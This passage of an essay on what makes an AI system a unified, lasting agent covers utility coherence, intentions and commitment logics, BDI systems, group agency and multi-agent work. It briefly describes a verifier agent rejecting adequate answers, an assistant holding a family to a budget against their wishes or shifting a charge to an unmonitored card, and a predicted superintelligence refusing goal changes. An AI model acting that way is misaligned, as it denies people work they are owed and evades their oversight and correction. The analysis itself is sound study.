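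Petersen also denies that such an agent's preferences must gradually become complete. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay. Petersen proves that if an agent doesn't know which choices are coming and no new options appear, no gaps in its preferences close. If new options appear, the number of incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

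The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Under Petersen's rule, an agent in John and David's position would also choose the contract if it could, because keeping the vetoes is worse by both sets of preferences. It would then act as if it ranked the three toppings, whether we call this a new preference or a plan. But the pizza argument works only where the parts can gain from a deal, so it gives the agent no reason to rank the egg against the album.

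### Six traits of a goal-directed agent

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, agrees that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, and looks instead at the thinking behind the behaviour. Ngo lists six traits, each of them a matter of degree:

| Trait | What the system does | Example of a system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A language model whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
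| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system limited to one form of plan |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever happens |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the one plan it judges best | A group whose members have different goals |
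| Flexibility | Changes its plan as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

Coherence is the trait that concerns unity, most directly unity across parts. Ngo applies it to groups as well as to single systems, and develops this idea in later work on agents as coalitions. Coherence also concerns persistence, because Ngo counts people whose goals change a lot over time as less coherent. In reply to a reader, Ngo added that an agent doesn't need to keep one goal forever, but must keep it "for more than a few minutes", with the whole system working towards it.

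Flexibility helps a goal persist when the original plan fails. Scale does not require persistence, though the two are easily confused. An assistant could plan today for the family's finances in 2040 and forget about them tomorrow. None of the six traits clearly requires unity across tasks.

Ngo also doubts that having a goal means maximising anything. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but most people would not think of it. An assistant whose utility is 1 if a plumber comes this week and 0 if not would maximise its expected utility by booking several plumbers in case one cancels. The family would find this strange. It would be just as strange to deny that an assistant that booked only one had the goal of getting the tap fixed.

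### A goal slot or a tangle

Carlsmith (2023), in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, contrasts two ways a system could be organised internally. A cleanly goal-directed system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. In a messy one, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and abilities.

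Carlsmith treats unified agency as a spectrum, admits it isn't fully clear, and places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes take a cookie from a jar without deciding to. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in the cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain messy to some extent, because shortcuts are efficient in familiar conditions. Messy systems can still seek power, as humans do.

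The household assistant seems to have a goal slot, since its notes contain "keep monthly bills under 400 dollars". The family can easily change 400 to 500, but the model's habits determine how it acts on that instruction. If it also tends to refuse every new subscription and choose the cheapest of any three offers, it may keep doing so after the limit rises. In ordinary months, we couldn't easily tell these habits from a single goal.

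Soares expects the first minds people build to be a mess, with no separate place for a goal that the rest of the mind serves. Their eventual goals would depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. Soares also predicts that by the time a system is far more intelligent than people, it will have resolved most of these tensions and will at least behave as if it had one goal. It would no longer let anyone change that goal by then. If Soares is right, inconsistency in today's assistants is weak evidence about later systems. But the prediction is hard to check in advance, and humans still have conflicting goals despite having had plenty of time to reflect.

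### What the assistant would have to do

On the strict version of this view, the household assistant would need to rank every combination of bills, comfort, free time and family wishes. It would have to trade these off at the same rates whether somebody asked about heating or birthday presents. Its agents for tariffs, payments and comfort would also have to use those rates, and a majority vote among them would not be enough.

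The four axioms compare options at a single moment, so the assistant could satisfy them with one utility function in March and another in April. If it pays 10 dollars to cancel a streaming service in April and another 10 to rejoin in May, the family has spent 20 dollars to go without the service for a month. To avoid such losses, the assistant needs either preferences that last or a plan that allows for changes in them. It does not need long-term goals, because an assistant that cared only about finishing the current conversation could also be consistent.

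To test the assistant, the family would first have to decide which outcomes count, because otherwise Shah's trick would make any behaviour count as consistent. They could then offer it the same trade-off between money and time in different conversations, much as researchers now measure how consistently language models choose. Adding a dollar to one option would help to distinguish indifference from a gap in the assistant's preferences.

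The family may not want the assistant to have a preference between every pair of options. If it has no preference between spending less this month and buying a train ticket to see the grandmother, it can ask them. Under the strict version of the view, such an assistant would not be a unified agent, although by Thornley's argument it need not lose any money.

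## The view that lasting agency requires commitments

With consistent preferences, the household assistant can always work out which plumber is best. But the family also needs it to settle on one, so that somebody can be home on Thursday at ten. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people do this through intention, which he treats as a separate state of mind. If he is right, a lasting agent needs intentions as well as stable preferences.

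### What an intention adds to a desire

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the fact that people decide in advance what to do, sometimes even when two options are equally attractive, and then plan around the decision. If a mother intends to be at home on Thursday for the plumber, she can move her office day to Friday, and the father can rely on her to open the door.

An agent can have conflicting desires without making a mistake. In Bratman's example, someone wants to play basketball and finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because intentions should fit together into one plan that could succeed if the agent's beliefs are true. This is why an intention is more than the strongest desire, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits to Bratman among others.

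In Bratman (2017), *Rational Planning Agency*, unfinished plans settle questions about the future, raise new questions about means, and filter out options that don't fit them. Once the mother has her plan, she has to work out how to get the cupboard under the sink emptied by Thursday, but she needn't consider a dentist's appointment at ten.

An assistant that intended to keep the bills under 400 dollars would treat the plumber's 30-dollar maintenance plan in the same way. It would decline it or find 30 dollars elsewhere, even if the offer came up in a conversation about the tap. Bratman's account connects persistence over time with unity across tasks because it requires all of an agent's intentions to fit into one overall plan.

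An agent can also try to do something without intending to do it. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. The player knows that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit, but each shot is so difficult that aiming at both makes sense. A player who hits one target does so intentionally. Yet the player can't rationally intend to hit both, and has no more reason to intend to hit one than the other. The assistant is in a similar position when it asks two busy plumbers for the same slot. It is trying to get each of them, but it should not plan the family's day around either until one accepts.

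### Why weighing everything afresh can fail

Suppose the assistant has constant preferences but no intentions, so it compares all the options again before every step. Moving the family to a new internet provider takes ten steps, from asking for a quote to returning the old router. Two providers are almost equally good, and because the model's judgements vary a little, each comparison has a 90% chance of favouring provider A and a 10% chance of favouring provider B. The chance that all ten favour A is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Otherwise the assistant will spend at least one step on B, and it may end up with two half-finished applications even though it preferred a cheap, reliable connection throughout.

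A decision theorist could reply that the assistant should take its progress into account. After seven steps with A, only three remain, while B would still need all ten, so the comparison should increasingly favour A. This is a good answer for an agent that remembers everything and can compare options without effort or error, but Bratman's argument is about agents with limited resources. An assistant that reviews every plumber in town before answering each email may well lose the Thursday slot.

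The assistant's runs also need to coordinate with each other. On Monday, the assistant can give the old provider notice for the end of the month only if it can count on a later run to have the new connection working by then. If the later run will decide everything afresh, the Monday run has to guess what it will choose. If both runs share an intention, the Monday run has much less to guess about.

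Sceptics ask why an agent should stick to a plan when dropping it looks better in the case at hand. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has used the phrase "psychic tidiness" in pressing this kind of objection. Bratman concedes that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully answer the objection, and adds that consistency and stability are part of how a planning agent governs itself over time. It is unclear whether an AI system governs itself in a way that would give it this further reason to keep its plans. The practical reasons for planning apply to any system with limited time and several runs to coordinate.

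### A goal that the agent cannot simply drop

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned these ideas into a formal logic. They describe commitment through the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives their definition of a persistent goal, which in simplified notation, leaving out the name of the agent, is

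Persistent(p) ≡ Wants(later p) ∧ Believes(¬p) ∧ Before( Believes(p) ∨ Believes(never p), ¬Wants(later p) ).

Here p is what the agent wants to bring about, for example that a plumber has agreed to come. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The clauses are:

- Wants(later p): the assistant wants a plumber to have agreed at some later time.
- Believes(¬p): it believes that no plumber has agreed yet.
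- Before(…): if it ever stops having this goal, it must first come to believe either that a plumber has agreed or that none ever will.

The last clause makes the goal a commitment. One busy plumber doesn't release the assistant from it, and neither does a more urgent request about birthday presents. The clause also concerns the future, so we cannot confirm it from the assistant's state at one moment. Creel points out that an agent needn't know the clause is true of it, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. The assistant may sincerely report that it is committed to the budget and still abandon it next week.

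The 400-dollar limit does not fit this definition well. A persistent goal is something the agent believes it has yet to achieve, whereas the family wants the assistant to maintain a state that may already exist. We can make the limit fit by splitting the budget into monthly goals. "March ended with bills under 400 dollars" is false until the end of March, when the assistant can check it and move on to April, but something then has to supply the April goal.

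Creel also discusses objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Cohen and Levesque had proved that a persistent goal eventually comes true if the agent never wrongly believes it has been achieved and does not come to believe it is impossible before dropping it. Singh applied this to the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps an unachieved goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop this one. It can do so only after believing that Kohl is at the top, and since it is never wrong about this, Kohl must be there, even if nobody has done anything to get him there.

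Creel addresses the problem by replacing the assumption that agents always drop their goals eventually. The example also shows that an agent can persist in a goal without working towards it. An assistant could keep the goal of getting a cheaper tariff for years, and so meet the definition, without ever looking for one.

Singh also objects that an agent cannot commit itself to an action it has just completed, because it believes the action is done. Creel answers that agents should intend actions together with their purposes. If the internet provider ignores an email, the assistant can intend to write again in order to get the reply it still doesn't have.

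### When the family changes its mind

Suppose the tap stops leaking before any plumber has answered. No plumber has agreed to come, but one still could, so under the definition above the assistant has to keep emailing. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call this sort of commitment fanatical. Their slightly different definition adds a reason, q:

Persistent(p, q) ≡ Believes(¬p) ∧ Wants(eventually p) ∧ Until( Believes(p) ∨ Believes(never p) ∨ Believes(¬q), Wants(eventually p) ).

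The last clause means that the agent keeps the goal until it forms one of the listed beliefs. The new item on the list is Believes(¬q), the belief that the reason no longer holds. If q is "the tap is leaking", the assistant can stop as soon as the mother tells it that the leak has stopped.

The choice of q matters even more for the budget. If q is "the family wants bills under 400 dollars", the assistant can drop the old limit and adopt the new one when the family raises it to 500. But if q is "lower bills are good for the family", the assistant may keep believing this and hold them to 400 against their wishes. A family that wants an assistant to be both persistent and easy to correct should therefore tie its goals to their requests, not to its own view of their interests.

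*Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes a framework of this kind, in which an agent adopts a goal on request and stays committed to it unless the requester cancels it. The agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, but may take it up again if it learns it was mistaken. This would help if the internet provider first denied having a cheaper tariff and later advertised one.

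All these definitions depend on what the agent believes. If the mother raises the limit in a message the assistant never reads, the assistant remains committed to 400 dollars. If the son persuades it that his parents have abolished the limit, it can drop the goal without breaking its commitment. A family worried about the son therefore also needs some check on the assistant's beliefs.

### Belief-desire-intention systems

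Engineers used Bratman's ideas in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. A BDI program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its desires and its intentions, which are the things it has committed to doing. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, selects goals compatible with its existing intentions, chooses plans for them and carries out the next step. Creel mentions that one such program, the Procedural Reasoning System, was first applied to fault detection on the Space Shuttle.

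The program also needs a rule for giving up intentions. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three:

| Commitment strategy | The agent keeps an intention until | If the tap stops leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | It keeps emailing, and would do so even if every plumber in town had retired |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded or that success is impossible | It keeps emailing as long as some plumber might come |
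| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal | It stops if the news changes its goal |

The single-minded strategy is close to a persistent goal without a reason q. The open-minded strategy suits the family better, but it provides stability only if the goals themselves are stable. For example, an open-minded assistant whose goals changed with every advertisement would have almost no lasting commitments.

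### Bold and cautious agents

An agent also has to decide how often to reconsider its plans. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and later vanish. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and some holes are worth more than others. A bold agent chose a hole, planned a route and did not reconsider until it had finished the plan, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The world kept changing while the agents planned. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured what share of the available points each agent won.

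Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because bold agents kept walking towards holes that had vanished. Bold agents had more of an advantage when planning took longer. They also improved if they reconsidered their plans after certain events, such as their target disappearing.

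The household assistant could use the same compromise. It might leave an internet contract alone until a letter about a price rise arrives, but check a plumber's availability much more often. Ideally it would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. There is no way to know this in advance, but events such as a letter or a message from the family can serve as a guide and take little computation to check.

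These experiments show that commitment helps when thinking is slow, but not that an agent must have commitments to be an agent. If models become so fast that reconsidering takes almost no time, this argument for boldness will weaken. The argument from coordination will remain, because the Monday run will still have to rely on what later runs do.

### What holds the commitment in a language-model agent

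In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, Smith and Cohen treat this kind of logic as a specification, not as formulas that agents have to manipulate. We can therefore apply it to the household assistant even though the assistant contains no such formulas.

| Function | What performs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the intention | Text in the context, saved notes and a task list | A summary omits the 400-dollar limit |
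| Checking for completion | Usually the model; sometimes a program that adds up the bills | The model mistakes "I'll try to come" for a booking |
| Dropping the intention | The model, by ending its run; the family, by cancelling; the control code, by enforcing a limit on steps | The run ends although the goal is still possible and the family still wants it |

If a summary leaves out the limit, the assistant loses it without having given it up. The assistant hasn't come to believe that it has met the limit, that it can't meet it, or that the family no longer wants it. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, an assistant that loses a goal this way in week three never had a persistent goal, however diligently it worked in weeks one and two.

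### Moving the commitment into a separate program

One remedy is to manage commitments outside the model. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent in which language models can only propose goals, hypotheses and actions. An ordinary program, the Executive, keeps the records and determines what the agent may treat as true. It accepts a rule about the world only after a prediction made before an action matches the result. A model's statement that it has finished a task isn't enough for the task to count as finished.

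Arjmandi distinguishes two failures that people usually group together as goal drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so the agent stops pursuing it. For example, the household assistant might forget about the budget. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but loses track of what the goal refers to. The assistant might remember to cancel a streaming service, but cancel the grandmother's instead of the son's.

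The Executive counters commitment drift by storing a plan for the model that chooses actions to consult. It counters binding drift by showing each goal next to the objects the goal concerns, at a fixed place in every prompt. Arjmandi turned these features off separately in a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games for testing AI agents, and ran each of the first three versions below three times. The scores are the share of steps on which the agent abandoned the reference plan or took the planned action on the wrong object.

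| Version of the agent | Abandoned the plan | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No repeated display of goals and objects | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No stored plan | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neither feature | Undefined | Undefined |

The 1.00 comes from two of the three runs, one of which had 394 scored steps; the third produced no plan to score against. In the version with no stored plan, the program worked out in the background what the full system would have planned but never showed this to the model. The score therefore shows that the model did not happen to follow a plan it had never seen, not that it forgot one. To measure forgetting, Arjmandi would have to show the model the plan once and then see how long the model followed it.

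The test of binding drift is also limited, because the Executive itself works out which object an action has hit and keeps wrong hits out of the agent's beliefs. In a second game, where more actions had specific targets, the agent's adherence to its goal was 0.964 with or without the repeated display. Code can lose track of objects too, as when an early bug credited 96 results to the wrong objects in a single run and made the agent appear to drift.

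Without either feature, the agent formed no hypotheses about the effects of its actions in any of four runs, so it never had a plan to abandon. The full agent formed them in all three of its runs.

None of the 52 runs, including those of the simpler agents used for comparison, completed a level. Arjmandi reports this prominently and does not claim that the design improves performance. The experiment does show that an agent can follow a plan held in code for dozens of steps, up to 96 scored steps in a single run of the full version, though the plan itself may still be bad.

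### Whether a commitment held in code is the system's own

One answer is that the assistant is committed, provided that we count the code as part of the system. People also use diaries and alarms to keep their commitments. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) argues that agency depends on how a system's components work together, not on any single component. Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't specify where the goal must be stored, so if the whole assistant reliably works towards the limit until one of the permitted reasons for stopping arises, it is committed, even if the model alone would forget.

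Some philosophers would give this answer for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, developed by Michael Thompson among others, on which someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, and intending is not a particular mental state. We might naturally say on a Wednesday that the assistant is switching the family's internet provider, even if no model will run until Friday. But this view has trouble with intentions to do things that need no preparation, such as blinking at three o'clock tomorrow.

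The opposite answer is that the code only constrains a model that has no commitment. A standing order at a bank also persists, but nobody thinks the bank's software intends to pay the rent. If a friend keeps your credit card to stop you from overspending, that doesn't mean you have decided to save. Similarly, a spending limit built into the payment software, as Foster advises, can keep the family within budget while the model goes on proposing purchases. But the limit doesn't guide the model's planning the way an intention does.

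The best way to choose between these answers is to look at how the stored commitment affects the rest of the system. Suppose the payment software blocks a 30-dollar charge. If the model then looks for savings elsewhere or asks the family, the limit does much of what Bratman expects an intention to do, and it seems fair to call the commitment the system's own. If the model moves the charge to a card that the software doesn't monitor, the commitment belongs only to the code. Arjmandi's agent is an intermediate case, because its models propose the goals and consult the stored plan, but the Executive decides what becomes a plan and when a goal has been achieved.

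An agent could be committed to a goal even if the family can cancel it. Ferreira argues that a personal assistant should act under a standing mandate that its user can revoke, and a human employee's commitments are often subject to the same condition. An employee who stops preparing a report when the manager cancels it may have been fully committed to it until then.

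## Whether several parts can make one agent

A company can be committed to delivering a report even if each employee knows about only one chapter. Similarly, the household assistant's agents for tariffs, payments and comfort might together pursue a goal that none of them pursues alone. Whether they could is partly a question about groups in general, which philosophers were studying long before language models existed.

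### When a group counts as an agent

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above the people who compose them. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives the argument in two steps. First, we can't make sense of what some organisations do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. Economists, for example, explain firms' behaviour by assuming that firms pursue profit. Second, if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is the same sort of reason we have for believing in gravity.

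List defines an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's intentional stance predicts a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and List takes the success of such predictions only as evidence that the thing has the right kind of internal states.

Many groups fall short of this. The pedestrians on a street have no common goal. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but List thinks the agency still lies with the individual workers. But the members of a group agent can disagree bitterly, as long as we still need the group's goals to explain what it does overall. So a conflict between the comfort agent and the tariff agent wouldn't prove that the household assistant is several agents, provided that the 400-dollar goal explained something that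 its parts' separate goals didn't.

### A vote that contradicts itself

Majority voting can give the assistant contradictory beliefs as well as circular preferences, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose the assistant should switch internet providers only if the old contract has no exit fee (p) and the new contract is cheaper (q). Three separate modules each read the documents, then vote on p, on q, and on whether both are true.

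| | p: no exit fee | q: new contract cheaper | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

List describes the same pattern in a court with three judges, and Pettit has argued that any group that forms collective judgements may face this problem, which he calls the discursive dilemma. If the assistant records the majority view on every question, it will note that there is no exit fee, that the new contract is cheaper, and that these are not both true. A later run that reads the first two notes will switch providers, and one that reads only the third will stay. If each module were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on p and q, independently of the others, the majority views would conflict in this way in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9% of the time.

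To be sure of avoiding this, the group has to give up the rule that the majority view on each question becomes the group's view. The modules could vote only on p and q and let a program work out the conclusion. The assistant would then switch, although two of its three modules would vote against switching. If they voted only on the conclusion, the assistant would stay with the old provider but have no agreed reason for doing so. Letting one module decide everything also ensures consistency, but then the other modules' votes have no effect.

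The group can even reach a conclusion that no member accepts. Suppose there is a third condition, r, that the new provider covers the family's street, and each module rejects a different one of the three conditions. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the program concludes that the assistant should switch, even though every module judges that it should not. List takes such results to help show that a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members' attitudes without being reducible to them in any simple way.

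List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social hardware instead of electronics. Companies and AI systems both combine information from different sources, and both have to be rational as a whole to work well. An agentic system containing several models faces this problem both as an electronic system and as a group. A good voting rule would give it one set of beliefs, but it would still need a goal and a way to keep that goal after the vote.

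### Agents made of smaller agents

Some researchers think that every agent consists of smaller agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and its members subagents, and applies Dennett's test at both levels. A company and its employees qualify if it is useful to treat both the company and each employee as agents.

Kulveit thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. Such a theory would have to represent agents at every level by the same kind of object, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. It would also have to represent goals or something like them, and describe conflicts between levels, such as when a superagent gains agency at its members' expense. Kulveit knows of no theory that does all this, and hopes one could eventually express what it means for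 a whole to be kind to its parts.

A comment on Kulveit's post proposes a small model of when a group has an intention of its own. A choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the single best choice. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both choose heads, the pair passes the test, because its goal could be to get two heads. If both toss coins, each agent passes, because tossing is its best choice if it expects the other to outguess any fixed choice. But the pair has no intention of its own, because whatever its goal, some fixed combination of heads and tails serves that goal at least as well as two tosses. The commenter calls the model extremely simplistic, and it would be hard to apply to agents that exchange thousands of messages.

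Ngo, whose six traits of a goal-directed agent include coherence, sketched a fuller theory in 2025 under the name of coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent's parts both cooperate and compete, and each part has parts of its own. Ngo starts from the standard account of how agents with utility functions merge, which is that the merged agent maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose the family has 100 dollars to spare, and one part of the assistant wants to spend it on heating while another wants to save it. Each part's utility is the number of dollars it gets. If heating gets x dollars and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent maximises

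0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x,

which is highest when heating gets all the money. If the weights are reversed, savings get everything, and if they are equal, the merged agent doesn't care how the money is divided. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split.

This depends on each dollar being worth as much as the last. If the fiftieth dollar of heating mattered less than the first, an even split could well be best. But Ngo's broader complaint is that nothing protects the parts' separate interests once they have merged. Each part also has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants the money.

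Ngo therefore proposes that the parts agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. For example, the heating part could divide the money into two piles and the savings part could choose one. For an agent as a whole, Ngo suggests a market in which the parts bet on what will happen, an auction in which they bid for the right to carry out a plan, and a vote on what to value. We could then read the agent's beliefs from the market prices and its goals from the vote. Ngo presents this as a rough sketch, and nobody has yet shown that bargaining between ordinary utility maximisers would lead to it. If Ngo is right, a coalition that keeps its internal agreements could be one agent even when its choices violate the independence axiom and so fit no single utility function.

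### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) provide some of the mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and treat the outcomes with high probability as the ones the agent favours. Member i's utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability the member gives it. They chose this because standard language-model training rewards the model for giving a high log-probability to the text it sees.

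If we add up the members' utilities with weights β that sum to 1, and turn the total back into probabilities, we get the logarithmic pool

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A member gains from joining if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution:

E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

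Suppose the assistant is choosing among three plumbers and has two equally weighted agents, one that judges them on price and one that judges them on speed.

| | Price agent | Speed agent | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling plumber | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.938 | 0.90 |
| Cheapest plumber | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Fastest plumber | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

For the cheapest plumber, the pool multiplies the square roots of 0.09 and 0.01, which gives 0.03. The fastest also gets 0.03 and the middling one 0.90. These add up to 0.96, so we divide each by 0.96 so that they sum to 1. With natural logarithms, each agent's average utility is −0.36 on its own, −0.32 in the pool and −0.45 in the simple average, so both agents gain from the pool and lose from the simple average.

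Pooling raises both agents' utility here because they already agree on the middling plumber and each gives very little weight to the other's second choice. If each gave the middling plumber only 0.5, its own second choice 0.4 and the other's second choice 0.1, pooling would lower both agents' utility from −0.94 to −1.10.

With only two outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can never both gain from pooling, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs. Suppose one agent gives the cheap plumber a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.6. The second agent gains because pooling raises the probability of its preferred plumber above 0.6, but the first loses because pooling lowers that probability below 0.9. If the agents prefer different plumbers, both lose.

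Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, a group of any size can have distributions whose logarithmic pool benefits every member. With simple averaging, some member always loses unless nobody's utility changes. They also prove that for some groups, no positive weights make every member better off. And if a member that gains is made of smaller agents, those smaller agents may lose. For example, a deal that suits the agent in charge of the family's comfort could be bad for the part of that agent that manages the heating.

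These results give the conditions under which a merger benefits its members, which helps us judge whether a coalition would be stable. They are much weaker evidence that any particular network contains such a coalition. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. We therefore learn little from finding one way to split a model, much as we learn little from finding some goal that fits a system's behaviour. Lee and colleagues accept that the subagents in their theory need not correspond to identifiable parts of a real model.

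Using probability in place of utility also blurs the difference between expecting something and wanting it. An agent that forecasts that electricity prices will rise would count as wanting them to rise. The theory also covers only one step at a time, so we can't use it to predict whether a coalition will last.

Lee and colleagues use the theory to explain why training a model to be helpful might make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a helpful component gains weight while the whole model's behaviour hardly changes, an opposing component must grow to offset it. The proof seems right, but it assumes that training leaves overall behaviour almost the same, and developers often train a model in order to change its behaviour.

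### Planning, knowledge and action from different suppliers

Others doubt that capable AI needs a unified agent at any level. The engineer Eric Drexler argued this in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each with a bounded task, which together could do whatever a single general agent could do, including developing new services. In later essays Drexler has compared such systems to the institutions behind large projects. Some teams draw up plans, others choose between them, and others carry out limited tasks within a budget, which is how people reached the Moon without any one mind directing the whole project.

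A related proposal divides agency into goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to act. The family could get these from different places. The parents set the 400-dollar limit, a program that reads bills supplies the knowledge, a model suggests ways to save, and the parents make the phone calls. Each component would be useful, but none on its own would be trying to keep the bills down. People already do something like this when they take directions from a map app, which plans the route but has no goal of its own about where they go.

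A planner without goals of its own is attractive for safety because it would have nothing to gain from resisting correction. People can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it. But it may be hard to train a very good planner that doesn't also acquire some goals, and these could distort its plans. For example, a planning service that had learned to favour long contracts would be a problem even if it made no payments itself.

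Critics reply that competition favours integrated agents. If the parents have to copy each bill into one service and the plan into another, they lose time and probably some of the details. An assistant that does everything saves them the trouble, so more people will buy it. By late 2026 there was some market evidence for this, since Dots and Muse both combined planning with access to users' accounts. But with separate components, a company can inspect or replace one without touching the others, and can use a specialist for each job.

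How the components connect matters more for unity. If software passes every bill to the planner and every plan to the payment program, month after month, the whole system has something that works as a belief and something that works as a goal, and it can act on them. By List's conditions, it could well be an agent even though none of its components is one. Dividing the work between suppliers prevents this only if something keeps interrupting the loop, such as a parent who reads each plan and sometimes refuses it.

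### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time, so the equations can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

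The result is impressive evidence that many agents can work toward one goal. A single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, and this one passed a computer check. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message, so they probably produced most of their output working separately, though they could still build on each other's findings.

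People provided much of the direction. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and wrote the prompts, asking some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff reassigned agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also replaced the model with a more fully trained version during the work. Agents could communicate only within their own group, so the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

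Whether we see unity here depends on where we draw the boundary. The groups were looking for opposite answers, which was a sensible way for the project as a whole to cover both possibilities. If we include the staff, the project looks rather like one of List's group agents, because it had a goal, revised its beliefs about which problem was most promising, and moved its members accordingly. If we leave the staff out, we can explain much of the agents' common purpose by the prompts they all received about the same problem.

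A better test of the agents' own unity would be whether they reassigned one another, without a new prompt from outside, when an approach failed. OpenAI's account gives no figures for this, or for how often agents duplicated or undid one another's work. The 88-hour run is also little evidence about persistence, because the staff kept renewing the instructions and the job ended when the proof was done.

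### When an agent puts its role first

Agents in a group can also serve their own roles at the expense of the shared goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a group in which some agents search for an answer and another, the verifier, checks it. The verifier keeps rejecting answers that are good enough, so the searchers start again, and a task that had succeeded can end in failure. In the family's case, a checking agent might reject one plumber after another because none will promise to arrive at exactly ten.

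Shen and colleagues argue that the verifier rejects good answers because it gives too much weight to its own goal of letting through only answers beyond doubt. Their example fits this explanation, but it would also fit a verifier that is bad at recognising correct answers. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could remind the verifier of the shared goal and see whether it rejects fewer good answers. We also can't tell from the example how common the problem is.

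One attempt to correct such failures added an agent that watches the work and steps in when it goes off course. In a system with five roles, this supervisor made performance worse when untrained, but raised the score by 5.34 points after being trained on the results of its interventions. Adding a supervisor therefore doesn't by itself make a group more unified. The improvement shows that better coordination was possible, but not how much of it came from resolving conflicts between roles and how much from correcting ordinary mistakes.

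### Cheating that spreads

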